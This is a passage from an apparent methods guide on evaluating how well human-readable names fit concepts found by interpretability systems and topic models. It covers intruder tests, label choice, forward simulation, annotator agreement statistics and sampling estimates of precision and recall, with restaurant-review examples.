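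Readers can also spot the intruder from clues unrelated to the concept. Paulo and Belrose highlighted as many words in the intruder as in the average genuine excerpt, so that the number of highlights wouldn't reveal it. But the intruder's highlights were random and may have fallen on words like "the", which could reveal it to someone who didn't know what the feature meant.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured such clues in a test on protein sequences. An automated judge picked the intruder from five items 34.3% of the time, and about three percentage points of that came from the position of the marks. Copying the pattern of marks from a genuine example onto the intruder removes this clue, but the amino acids under the marks still differed. On questions without the position clue, a simple rule based on those amino acids found 37.1% of the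 intruders, more than the judge did. For restaurant reviews, an evaluator could try rules such as "pick the longest text" or "pick the one with the highest rating". If a rule does as well as people, their accuracy is poor evidence that they recognised the concept.

Some intruders have the property they are supposed to lack. In the protein test, the feature also fired somewhere inside the intruder in 5.8% of questions. The same thing happens with reviews if the system misses a long wait and the evaluator uses that review as the intruder. A careful reader will then see four reviews about waiting and have to guess. Someone should read the intruders before the test and replace any that have the property.

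### Coherent groups with bad names

Intruder detection tests the group of texts but not its name. If four reviews complain of cold soup and the system calls them "slow service", people will easily find intruders even though the name is wrong. The test also can't show that a name is too broad for its group, such as "food problems" for these reviews, or too narrow.

| Test | People see | What a high score supports |
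|---|---|---|
| Word or text intrusion | Members of one group and an outsider | The group has a recognisable theme |
| Topic intrusion | A text and several word lists | The system assigns suitable groups to the text |
| Label intrusion | A text, several suitable names and a wrong one | The names suit the text better than the wrong one does |
| Label choice | A text, one right name and several wrong ones | The right name stands out from the others |
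| Forward simulation | An explanation of a model, then new texts | The explanation as a whole helps people predict the model |

People may recognize a group of texts even when its concept is hard to name. In the ECO-Concept study, people found 83% of the intruders for Cockatiel's film-review concepts, although Sun and colleagues counted only 35% of those concepts as having a clear meaning. The reviews in that dataset are either positive or negative, so people may have spotted many intruders by their tone. Across 56 features, Paulo and Belrose found only a moderate correlation (0.50) between people's intruder accuracy and a score for how well a language model could detect matching texts from a written explanation.

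Several names can also seem to suit the same group. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, describe a topic in political texts that one reader might call "healthcare" and another "medical research". A researcher studying whether drug companies' donations change what politicians talk about would draw a different conclusion from each name, and no intruder test could show which name is right.

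Researchers can learn more by giving people several tasks in the same study. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people found an intruder among five images, chose another image that belonged to a group, and named a group in one or two words.

### Choosing the right label

Ying and colleagues designed two tasks to test the names themselves. In label intrusion, workers read a Facebook post and saw four labels, three for the topics most strongly associated with the post and one for another topic. Workers picked the label least related to the post. In label choice, which Ying and colleagues call "optimal label", one of the four labels was for the post's main topic, and workers picked the label that best summarised the post. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

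To check whether the tasks could distinguish good labels from worse ones, the research team prepared two sets for the same 20 topics. Team members wrote the careful set after reading each topic's main words and 50 of its posts. Research assistants wrote the quick set from the words alone. One topic was "Student Loan/Debt" in the careful set and "Economy" in the quick one. Another coder, who saw both sets in random order along with the posts, preferred the careful label for 19 of the 20 topics.

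All the posts in the test were about domestic policy. The wrong labels came either from other domestic topics or from international and military ones.

| Task and source of the wrong labels | Careful labels | Quick labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion, domestic | 70% | 49% |
| Label intrusion, international or military | 93% | 94% |
| Label choice, all domestic | 79% | 72% |
| Label choice, all international or military | 96% | 92% |

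The quick labels did as well as the careful ones with distant intruders, but 21 percentage points worse with close ones. An evaluator who used only distant intruders would have seen no reason to read 50 posts per topic. How close the intruders need to be depends on how the labels will be used. Either set could work for a study that only separates domestic from foreign policy, but a study that compares student debt with government budgets needs the careful labels, and even those led to mistakes in 30% of the harder label intrusion questions.

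Ying and colleagues paid workers 8 cents per question, and a batch of 500 usually cost between $20 and $60 and took a few hours. Workers trained on examples first, and about one question in ten had a known answer, which exposed careless work. When the researchers repeated the batches, they got nearly the same results.

Both tasks take their right answers from the system, which can be mistaken. If a topic model files a post about farm subsidies under "Higher Education/Job Training", a worker who picks "Agriculture" has read the post correctly but is marked wrong. A low score may therefore come from a bad name or from bad assignments, and someone has to read the failed questions to find out which.

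Vague names can do well in label intrusion. "Interesting aspects" rarely looks unrelated to a review, so people will seldom pick it by mistake when it is one of the three suitable labels. When it is the intruder, its vagueness makes it hard to find. In label choice, people will usually choose "menu variety" over "interesting aspects" for a review that praises a long menu. But Ying and colleagues noticed that workers tend to prefer specific labels for a single post even when the topic is much broader. People might choose "broken dishwasher" over "kitchen problems" for one review even if that label fits almost none of the concept's other reviews, so each name needs testing on many texts.

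### Predicting the model's answer

Forward simulation tests whether concepts help people anticipate what a model will do. People study an explanation of the model, then predict its answers to new texts. They get a point for each prediction that matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into three phases. Participants first read a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. They then see example texts with the model's answers and, optionally, the concepts behind each answer. Finally, they predict the model's answers to new texts without seeing any explanation. In a comparison group or condition, participants do the same without ever seeing the concepts. The difference between the two scores measures how much the concepts helped.

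The condition without concepts is essential because people can often predict a model's answers by doing the task themselves. Suppose a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly as positive or negative, a reader classifies 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of reviews without any explanation. If the evaluator chooses reviews so that the model misclassifies half of them, agreement falls to 50%, and a reader has to understand how the model behaves to do better.

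Sun and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 participants on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation. They then saw one system's explanation, predicted the system's answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 4.52 | 71% | 4.44 |
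| Cockatiel | 97% | 4.13 | 83% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83% | 4.22 | 78% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95% | 4.28 | 78% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98% | 4.45 | 87% | 4.55 |

On beer reviews, people were most confident and least accurate when they had no explanation, so confidence is a poor substitute for the prediction test. The gains in accuracy were large, but participants saw how much each concept contributed to each class for the very text they were predicting. Someone who sees that most of the evidence points to "positive" can give that answer without understanding any of the names. *ConSim* leaves explanations out of the last phase for this reason. The lead over Cockatiel is also only about one answer in 60 on beer reviews and two in 60 on news.

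Even without that leak, a good simulation score may not depend on good names. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of classifiers, including one that identifies professions from biographies. In one comparison between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method produced a concept described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which counted as evidence for "dentist". Another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted as evidence against it. The dentistry concept is far more informative about dentists, but the two methods had the same average score, 0.71. The language models could recognise a dentist's biography without the concepts, and apparently made little use of them.

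Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_0" prevents this but rewards explanations that only restate the labels. When Poché and colleagues used the class names themselves as concepts, which in effect told the simulator that Class_0 goes with "surgeon", this empty explanation beat every real method. They recommend using it as a baseline, including many texts that the model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. Their simulators were fairly small language models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better. People who already know what a surgeon does could take the same shortcuts.

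Forward simulation also gives one score to a whole explanation, so a single bad name among 20 may go unnoticed. An evaluator can test whether the names matter by adding a condition that shuffles them among the concepts. If people predict the model just as well when the "menu variety" concept is labeled "slow service", the correct names weren't helping them.

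## Measuring whether annotators apply a name in the same way

In an agreement test, several people read the same texts and decide separately whether the concept is present in each one, and the evaluator counts how often their decisions match. Unlike label choice and label intrusion, this test needs no right answers. If careful readers disagree about which reviews describe "professional service", the name doesn't identify one definite property, even if it sounded clear when they rated it.

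Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if different annotators give consistently similar answers, they have probably understood the instructions in a similar way. If their answers are not consistently similar, either some annotators are wrong or the categories don't suit the texts.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer. It is hard to compare across studies because some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the possible answers. Two people who choose at random will agree on about half of yes-or-no questions, but only about a third of questions with three possible answers. Chance agreement is also higher when one answer is much more common than the others.

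Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed raw agreement. Aₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator answered at their usual rates regardless of the text. If the two annotators say yes to shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts, then Aₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

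Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between answers paired at random from the whole pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items and disagree on four, so Dₒ is 0.40. Their 20 answers include 6 of one kind and 14 of the other, so a random pair differs with probability 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

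| Coefficient | Annotators | Where the chance rate comes from | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each annotator's own answer rates | The same two people label every text |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | All answers pooled | Every text gets the same number of answers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | All answers pooled | Some answers are missing, or the answers form a scale |

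For unordered categories and a reasonable number of texts, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are nearly identical. They differ more when the answers have an order, because alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people rate 12 items from 1 to 5, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.85 if each is weighted by the squared difference between the ratings. If concepts are scored −1 (negative), 0 (uncertain) or +1 (positive), squared weighting counts a disagreement between positive and negative four times as much as one between positive and uncertain.

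Cohen's kappa and alpha can differ noticeably when one annotator says yes much more often than the other. If one person marks 60 of 100 reviews as "long wait" and another marks only 20, all of them among the 60, they agree on 60 reviews (20 marked by both and 40 by neither). This gives a kappa of 0.29 and an alpha of 0.17. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rate of yes answers, which gives a lower figure than the pooled rate used for alpha. Alpha estimates how well any two annotators would agree.

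In *The Kappa Statistic*, Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) prefer Cohen's kappa for most labelling of dialogue, where annotators tend to use labels at different rates, but they recommend also reporting a coefficient that pools those rates. Artstein and Poesio reply that the choice should depend on which kind of chance agreement the researcher has in mind, regardless of how much the annotators' rates differ. Someone testing a concept name usually wants to know how other readers will apply it, which favours alpha.

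### Rare concepts

Two pairs of annotators can have the same raw agreement and very different kappas. In the table below, each pair labels 100 reviews and agrees on 88 of them.

| | Rare concept | Common concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 44 |
| Both say no | 80 | 44 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.76 | 0.50 |
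| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.76 |

With the rare concept, each annotator says yes to 14 of the 100 reviews, so they would agree on 76% of the reviews by chance (0.14² + 0.86²). Artstein and Poesio cite a more extreme case, in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so 90% agreement is worse than chance.

The lower kappa for the rare concept reflects a real difference in agreement, not just a quirk of the formula. Of the 20 reviews that at least one annotator marked for the rare concept, both marked only 8 (40%), compared with 44 of 56 (79%) for the common concept. Most of the agreement on the rare concept comes from reviews that neither annotator marked.

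Reporting agreement separately for yes and no shows this. Agreement on yes is twice the number of items both annotators marked yes, divided by the total number of yeses they gave, which is 16/28 = 0.57 for the rare concept. The same calculation for no gives 160/172 = 0.93. One annotator would also have a precision of 0.57 if the other's labels were treated as correct, so a system with that precision on this concept may be doing as well as a person.

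The same pattern appears in real labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts per concept. They worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases.

| Concept | Average raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
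| Gun control | 72% | 0.41 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

"Commercial issues" had slightly higher raw agreement than "fiscal policy" but half the alpha. It was one of four concepts for which fewer than 14% of the labels were yes. All four had raw agreement above 85% but an alpha below 0.45.

Rare concepts also make the coefficients unstable. If two annotators both say yes to 3 of 100 reviews and each says yes alone to 2 more, kappa is 0.58. If one of them changes a single joint yes to a no, it falls to 0.42. Adding texts that are likely to have the property, for example by drawing half the sample from those on which the concept fires, reduces this instability. However, the coefficient then describes the enriched sample and will usually be higher than for the whole collection. Such a sample also underrepresents texts that have the property but that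 the system missed.

### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value and 0.80 as good. In their widely used 1977 scale, Landis and Koch call 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", although they admit that the divisions are arbitrary. None of these thresholds comes from a calculation. Artstein and Poesio say that the acceptable level is debated and depends on the purpose of the study.

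A fixed cut-off also ignores sampling error. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.77 for the rare concept above, so 100 reviews are too few to tell whether agreement on it is poor or good. For the common concept, the interval is about 0.63 to 0.89.

Published research often falls short of the conventional levels. Nakamura and colleagues checked two studies that had kept each annotator's labels and had detailed written instructions for labelling, called codebooks. The original annotators' average alpha was 0.56 for nostalgic rhetoric and 0.45 for a task with three categories. Those labels may still be good enough to compare averages over thousands of sentences, where many errors cancel out, but they would be a poor basis for telling a restaurant owner that a particular review complains about the service.

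### Agreement on "ambition", "envy" and "advocacy"

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, needed labelled texts to train probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a language model's internal activity. They began with a draft definition of each concept. A language model wrote example texts without seeing the draft, and the researchers labelled them separately, using the draft and their intuition. They added any feature they noticed themselves relying on that the definition lacked, and removed features that didn't matter. Two or three rounds of this revision were enough.

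Under the final definitions, "envy" requires resentment or discontent at someone else's perceived advantage, which the envious person lacks and wants. "Ambition" requires a character to want a goal, result or higher status and to pursue it through effort, skill or courage. Four annotators then labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both. If about half the texts had the concept, two annotators agreed on about 88% of all the texts on average.

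Annotators gave every text a yes or no and could also flag it as borderline. Abdelwahab and colleagues kept a text in three situations:

- All four annotators agreed, and at most one flagged it.
- Three agreed against one, and nobody flagged it.
- Three agreed against one, and only the dissenter flagged it.

These rules keep a text only if its majority label would survive a changed answer from the person who flagged the text. A three-to-one vote is excluded if someone in the majority flagged the text, because the vote would be tied if that person switched. The rules left 360 texts for ambition and 471 for envy.

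Discarding texts is a sensible way to get dependable labels, but it makes later results look better. A language model that classified the remaining texts matched the majority labels 98% of the time for ambition and 93% for envy. If it had matched half of the 37 discarded ambition texts, its overall match rate would have been about 94%. Researchers who discard texts should therefore report both the number discarded and the results for the full set.

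The kappa of 0.75 is probably also higher than the same definitions would get on ordinary prose. A language model wrote the texts in pairs, one with the concept and one meant to be unrelated to it, so there were fewer borderline cases than in a novel or a set of emails. A single annotator labelled the texts for the study's other two concepts, "investigation" and "democracy". The classifier's 92% accuracy on those texts therefore measures agreement with one person, and we don't know whether a second annotator would have chosen the same labels.

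In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on names that a machine had proposed. Their tool, LLooM, uses language models to find concepts in a collection of texts, write a yes-or-no question for each concept, and score every text. Two members of the research team labelled political social media posts for four of the concepts, each judging 400 posts in total. The team used Cohen's kappa because there were two raters, the labels were yes or no, and the samples were roughly balanced.

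| Name and question | Two people | LLooM and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy: does the text advocate for a cause or issue? | 0.60 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| Event: is the text related to an event? | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.57 |
| Political Party Positions: does it mention parties' positions or actions? | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.70 |
| Social Justice Focus: does it emphasize working towards a just future? | 0.64 | 0.46, 0.53 |

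The figures for agreement between the two people are too close together to rank the names, since each is based on only about 100 posts. "Event" has the lowest, which isn't surprising, because almost any political post is related to some event. For "advocacy", both people agreed with LLooM more than with each other. LLooM's scores came from GPT-3.5, which has long since been replaced, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems. The agreement between the two people is still informative, and it was below 0.67 for three of the four names.

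### Finding the cause of disagreement

A low agreement coefficient can come from the name, the texts, the annotators or the instructions. Artstein, in a chapter on annotator agreement, warns that a single figure can hide these differences and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data, not just to accept or reject a set of labels. The table lists the usual signs of each cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
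|---|---|---|
| One annotator disagrees with all the others | The annotator | Compare answer rates, then repeat some texts |
| Nearly all the disagreement is about a few texts | The texts | Read them for mixed, garbled or missing content |
| The disputed texts raise a question that the record doesn't answer | The instructions | Add a rule and label new texts |
| People disagree about ordinary texts even after new rules | The name | Narrow it, split it or drop it |

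Calculating the coefficient for each pair of annotators shows whether one person is responsible for the disagreement. If Ana and Ben have a kappa of 0.78 with each other but about 0.40 with Carl, the next step is to compare how often each annotator says yes. Carl may have a lower threshold, in which case he will mark most of the reviews they mark and many others. Lam and colleagues found that many of LLooM's extra yeses came from such a difference. For example, LLooM applied "advocacy" to a post thanking Pennsylvania Democrats for organising, donating and voting, but a human annotator did not.

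If Carl says yes about as often as the others but to different reviews, he may be careless or may understand the name differently. Giving him some of the same reviews again a week later will help to tell which, because a careless annotator will contradict himself, while one who understands the name differently will mostly repeat his answers.

Annotators may also differ in what they know. In Lam and colleagues' data, a politician's post promised to secure resources for Head Start, an American preschool programme for low-income families. A human annotator who knew the programme marked the post as advocacy, but LLooM did not. A record can settle such cases by including a rule on whether annotators may use knowledge from outside the text.

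An evaluator can check whether annotators' disagreement comes from the texts by seeing whether other readers disagree about them too. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models label the same texts with the same codebooks as the three people. They then set one person aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't. They measured how often the models matched the person set aside, repeated this for each person and averaged the results. For the seven concepts with higher human agreement, the models matched that person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. For the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

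There are only two possible answers, so when two people disagree, the third person's answer always decides the majority. The 66% therefore means that the models sided with the majority on about two thirds of the texts that split the three people, compared with half if they had guessed. The models also disagreed with one another far more on texts that divided people.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models struggle with the same texts because the texts or rules are ambiguous, and that a mismatch with a human label is not automatically the model's error. The evidence that they struggle with the same texts is strong, but ambiguity isn't the only explanation. A difficult text with one right answer would also cause disagreement among both people and models. Reading the disputed texts is the only way to distinguish these cases.

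A smaller comparison in the same study separates the effect of the texts from the effect of the annotators. For "climate security" and "fiscal policy", both crowd workers and political scientists specialising in the subject labelled the ten texts on which the models disagreed least and the ten on which they disagreed most.

| Texts | Specialists agree with each other | Crowd workers agree with each other |
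|---|---|---|
| Models disagree least | 93% | 60% |
| Models disagree most | 60% | 66% |

Specialists nearly always agreed on the texts in the first row, so those texts and their instructions were usable, and the low figure for crowd workers was due to the workers. In the second row, even specialists did little better than chance, so hiring better annotators would not have helped. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few texts, but the drop for specialists is large.

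When the instructions have a gap, annotators tend to disagree about the same question repeatedly. For example, one of the texts that Nakamura and colleagues list as ambiguous for "fiscal policy" is a loan condition under which a country halved its fees for registering a business. One reader could call that a cut in government revenue and another a business reform. A rule about fees would settle this text and every similar one.

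Merging answers can locate a gap more exactly. Krippendorff, in a journal article, lists this among alpha's uses, and kappa works the same way. Take the "Build Quality" record, with its four answers, and two annotators who agree on 80 of 100 reviews:

- They agree on positive for 30, negative for 20, uncertain for 5 and not applicable for 25.
- For 16 reviews, one says uncertain and the other not applicable, with each annotator saying uncertain for 8 of them.
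- For 4 reviews, one says positive and the other negative, again evenly split.

Kappa is 0.72 when the evaluator treats the four answers as separate categories, and rises to 0.94 when the evaluator merges "uncertain" with "not applicable". The annotators agree almost completely about build quality and differ mainly in choosing between those two answers, which both score 0.

When none of these causes fits, the name itself is the most likely cause of low agreement. Three attentive readers agreed no better than chance on "emotive rhetoric", even though it had a definition and rules. One of the speeches listed as ambiguous praises a colleague for fighting for her local hospital. It is warm and polite, and whether it is emotive depends on how much feeling the reader expects in a parliamentary speech. Breadth also lowers agreement, as Hoyle and colleagues found with broad topics.

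Borderline flags also help to interpret disagreements. If both annotators flag a review and then answer differently, they have recognised the same difficulty. If they disagree and neither flags it, that is a worse sign for the name, because each probably thinks the answer is obvious, which suggests that the name has two readings.

### Name, description and examples

Most agreement studies give annotators the full concept record, but readers of an explanation often see only the name. To find out how much the name conveys by itself, an evaluator can give the same texts to three groups of annotators. The first group sees only the name, the second sees the name, description and rules, and the third sees all of these plus examples.

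These invented results are for two names from restaurant reviews. The last column compares the majority labels of the group that saw only the name with those of the group that saw everything.

| Name | Alpha, name alone | Alpha, with description | Alpha, with examples | Alpha between the groups' majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Menu variety" | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| "Hot food" | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

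Agreement on "menu variety" doubles when annotators see the description, so most of the meaning was in the record rather than the name. The labels based on the full record may be fine, but a reader who sees only "menu variety" in an explanation won't know what those labels mean. Renaming the concept "praises a wide choice of dishes" would put some of the description in the name.

"Hot food" does very well in the first three columns but fails in the last. People who saw only the name took it to mean temperature, while the record defines it as spiciness. People within each group agreed with each other, but the groups were judging different properties, so an evaluator who compared only the alphas within groups would miss the problem.

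Examples can help annotators with borderline cases that a description covers only in general terms. But they can also lead annotators to read the concept too narrowly. If every positive example of "long wait" mentions a queue at the door, some annotators will not apply the name to reviews about slow kitchens. Varied examples, including a few texts that almost fit the concept but don't, reduce this risk.

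Nakamura and colleagues provide some evidence about which parts of a record matter, though from models instead of people. They included or left out each of six parts of their instructions, and ran seven open models on all 64 combinations. Classification rules raised agreement with the human labels by about 3.1 percentage points, a list of related terms and phrases by 1.6, and a definition by 0.6. The human annotators had the full instructions, so these results show what helps a model reproduce their labels, but not how well people would agree without the rules.

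A more thorough rewrite had a much larger effect. Human agreement on whether a Cold War document was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and added guidance for documents that mixed political and military content. The same three people labelled the same documents both times, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers also randomly assigned crowd workers to one version or the other, and those with the revised instructions coded better. Two of the smaller language models did worse with the revised instructions, perhaps because the new text was longer and more complicated.

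### When disagreement is legitimate

Some researchers object to treating every disagreement as a fault. The meaning of a text depends partly on the reader, so two careful people can read the same sentence differently without either making a mistake. A joke about a waiter's accent may seem friendly to one reader and insulting to another. A rule that forces one answer would raise the agreement coefficient by removing a real difference between readers from the labels.

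The objection is sound for concepts that depend on a reader's reaction, but people can also use it to excuse any bad name. Comparing agreement within groups of annotators to agreement overall helps to distinguish real differences in reaction from a bad name. For example, if younger annotators have an alpha of 0.75 among themselves on "offensive remark", older ones have 0.78, and everyone together has 0.45, then each group is applying a consistent standard, but the standards differ. If alpha were about 0.45 within each group as well, age would not explain the disagreement, and the name would more likely be vague.

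When annotators legitimately differ over what counts as an "offensive remark", a reader who sees that name in an explanation can't tell whose standard the model has learned. The analyst should record which group's judgment counts, or replace the concept with one that readers can check, such as "mocks a person's accent".

If the concept has to stay as it is, the report should include the share of annotators who said yes to each text, along with agreement within and between groups. Nakamura and colleagues also propose bounds for the share of texts with the property:

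lowest share = (clear yeses) / N

highest share = (clear yeses + ambiguous texts) / N

Out of 1,000 reviews, an analyst might find 180 that clearly describe friendly staff, 720 that clearly don't, and 100 that a reasonable reader could place either way. The share of reviews that describe friendly staff is then between 18% and 28%. If the analyst counted every ambiguous review as a no and reported only 18%, readers wouldn't know that the figure depends on that choice.

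The bounds are reliable only if the labels on clear texts are right. Missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while calling a clear text ambiguous only makes it wider than necessary. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another answer is defensible. If half the collection is ambiguous, the range will be too wide to be useful, and the analyst should re-examine the name and its record.

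### Agreement on the wrong property

High agreement does not prove that a name is valid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Annotators can also agree on a wrong answer because they take the same shortcut, especially when they are tired or paid per text.

Two annotators might apply the name "wait over 30 minutes" to every review that contains the word "wait". If 20 of 100 reviews contain it, both annotators mark the same 20, and kappa is a perfect 1. But only 12 of the 20 describe a long wait, and the rest use the word in phrases like "can't wait to come back". Another 5 reviews describe an hour's delay without using the word. Against the literal meaning of the name, the labels have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.71. A system that learned the same shortcut would match these labels perfectly, and the evaluator would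 report that the concept was valid.

Discussion between annotators can also raise agreement without improving the record. People who discuss difficult cases often settle on unwritten rules, such as never counting a wait for the bill. Their labels will match, but a new annotator with only the record won't reproduce them. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion for this reason and accept that a trained team would probably have agreed more. A team that discusses cases should write each decision into the record and then test the record on someone who took no part in the discussion.

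Shared shortcuts are easiest to catch with texts for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. An evaluator could add ten reviews that use the word "wait" without describing a delay, and ten that describe a long delay without using the word. Annotators who look for a delay will sort them correctly, while those who rely on the word will get nearly all 20 wrong and still agree with each other.

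## Checking that a name fits the texts it fires on

Once annotators apply a name in the same way and without shortcuts, their decisions can serve as reference labels for checking the system. The check needs texts on which the concept fires, to find false alarms, and texts on which it doesn't, to find misses. Feldhus and Kopf's survey found that researchers usually show people only the texts that activate a concept most strongly, so these tests can't find misses.

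### Estimating precision and recall from a sample

Suppose the concept "long wait" fires on 500 of 10,000 restaurant reviews. Labelling all 10,000 would take weeks, but 300 reviews are enough for a first estimate:

1. Fix the meaning. The concept record states how long a wait has to be and whether waiting for a table counts, and nobody changes it during the labelling.
2. Draw 100 of the 500 firing reviews at random, so that weak firings have the same chance of selection as strong ones, and 200 of the 9,500 silent reviews.
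3. Shuffle all 300 together and hide the system's decisions. Annotators who know that the concept fired on a review will look harder for a wait.
4. Have at least two people label every review separately, measure their agreement, and then settle the differences.
5. Scale each result up to the part of the collection it came from.

The annotators find a long wait in 90 of the 100 firing reviews, so precision is 0.90 and about 450 of the 500 firings are right. They also find one in 10 of the 200 silent reviews. A miss rate of 5% sounds low, but 5% of 9,500 is 475 reviews:

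recall = correct firings / (correct firings + misses) = 450 / (450 + 475) = 0.49

The counts need to be scaled before calculating recall because each firing review in the sample represents 5 reviews in the collection, while each silent one represents 47.5. Without scaling, the calculation is 90 / (90 + 10), which gives an incorrect recall of 0.90.

Both results are uncertain. The 95% interval for precision runs from 0.83 to 0.94, which hardly affects recall, but the uncertainty in the miss rate affects it far more. Ten misses in 200 are compatible with a true rate between 2.7% and 9.0%, or about 260 to 850 missed reviews, and this alone puts recall between 0.35 and 0.63. With 40 misses in 800 silent reviews, the range for recall would narrow to between 0.41 and 0.56. If none of the 200 silent reviews contained a long wait, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and recall could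 be as low as 0.76.

The evaluator can save work by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the silent reviews contain words such as "wait", "queue" or "minutes". The evaluator labels 100 of these and finds 40 long waits, then labels 100 of the other 8,500 and finds one. Scaling up gives 400 + 85 = 485 misses, nearly the same estimate as before, but with a standard error about a third smaller. The evaluator still has to sample from the 8,500, because customers also describe waiting in words that aren't on the list.

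Annotators' mistakes on silent texts can change the recall estimate a lot. If four of the ten reviews marked as misses did not describe a long wait, the estimate would rise from 0.49 to 0.61. Rereading only those ten would catch reviews wrongly marked as misses but not misses the first annotator overlooked, so the second annotator has to read all 200.

### What the strongest examples hide

Suppose the evaluator divides the 500 reviews the concept fired on into fifths by how strongly it fired, and the sample happens to contain 20 reviews from each fifth.

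| Firing strength | Reviews with a long wait |
|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 20 of 20 |
| Second fifth | 20 of 20 |
| Middle fifth | 19 of 20 |
| Fourth fifth | 17 of 20 |
| Weakest fifth | 14 of 20 |

Someone who read only the reviews where the concept fires most strongly would report a precision of 1.00. They would not learn that the system misses about half of the reviews about long waits, because even a complete list of firing texts leaves out the missed reviews.

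The full table helps set the threshold. If the system stopped firing on the weakest fifth, precision would rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but it would lose about 70 correct firings and recall would fall to 0.41.

Naming a feature from only its strongest examples can also make the name too narrow. HypotheSAEs, which names features to find predictors of an outcome, normally prompts its language model with texts from the top tenth of a feature's activations. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, this produced names such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that fired on European leaders more generally. Movva and colleagues therefore drew examples from the top fifth for one set of Wikipedia articles and from the top half for congressional bills. They describe the choice as a judgement call, because how specific a name should be depends on what the analyst needs.

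*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different practice as typical, in which the language model reads a small set of documents from across the feature's whole range of activations. That makes an overly narrow name less likely, but a small set can still lack texts that fit the name but don't activate the feature.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

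A bad name can cause a poor fit even if the system is consistent. Suppose a concept fires on 500 of the 10,000 reviews, nearly all of them complaints about slow service, and the analyst has three possible names for it.

| Name | Firing reviews that fit | All reviews that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow service" | 450 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "Complaints about the service" | 490 | 1,400 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
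| "Slow to bring the bill" | 60 | 65 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

A name that is too broad has high precision and low recall, because it fits the firing texts and many others. A name that is too narrow has low precision and high recall. Some papers swap the two terms. Movva and colleagues, for example, treat the name as a prediction of where the feature fires, so their precision is recall in this table.

"Long wait" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.49, which could mean that the name is too broad or that the system overlooks many long waits. The evaluator has to read the missed reviews to find out which. If six of the ten missed reviews are about waiting for a table, while the firing reviews are all about waiting for food, the name is too broad. Changing it to "long wait for food" reduces the estimated number of misses to 190 and raises recall to 0.70. If the missed reviews describe the same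 kinds of wait as the firing reviews, a new name won't help, and the builder has to improve the concept question or the model that answers it. In both cases, the evaluator needs a new sample to test the change, because the old one was used to choose it.

### The measurement test in Text Bottleneck Models

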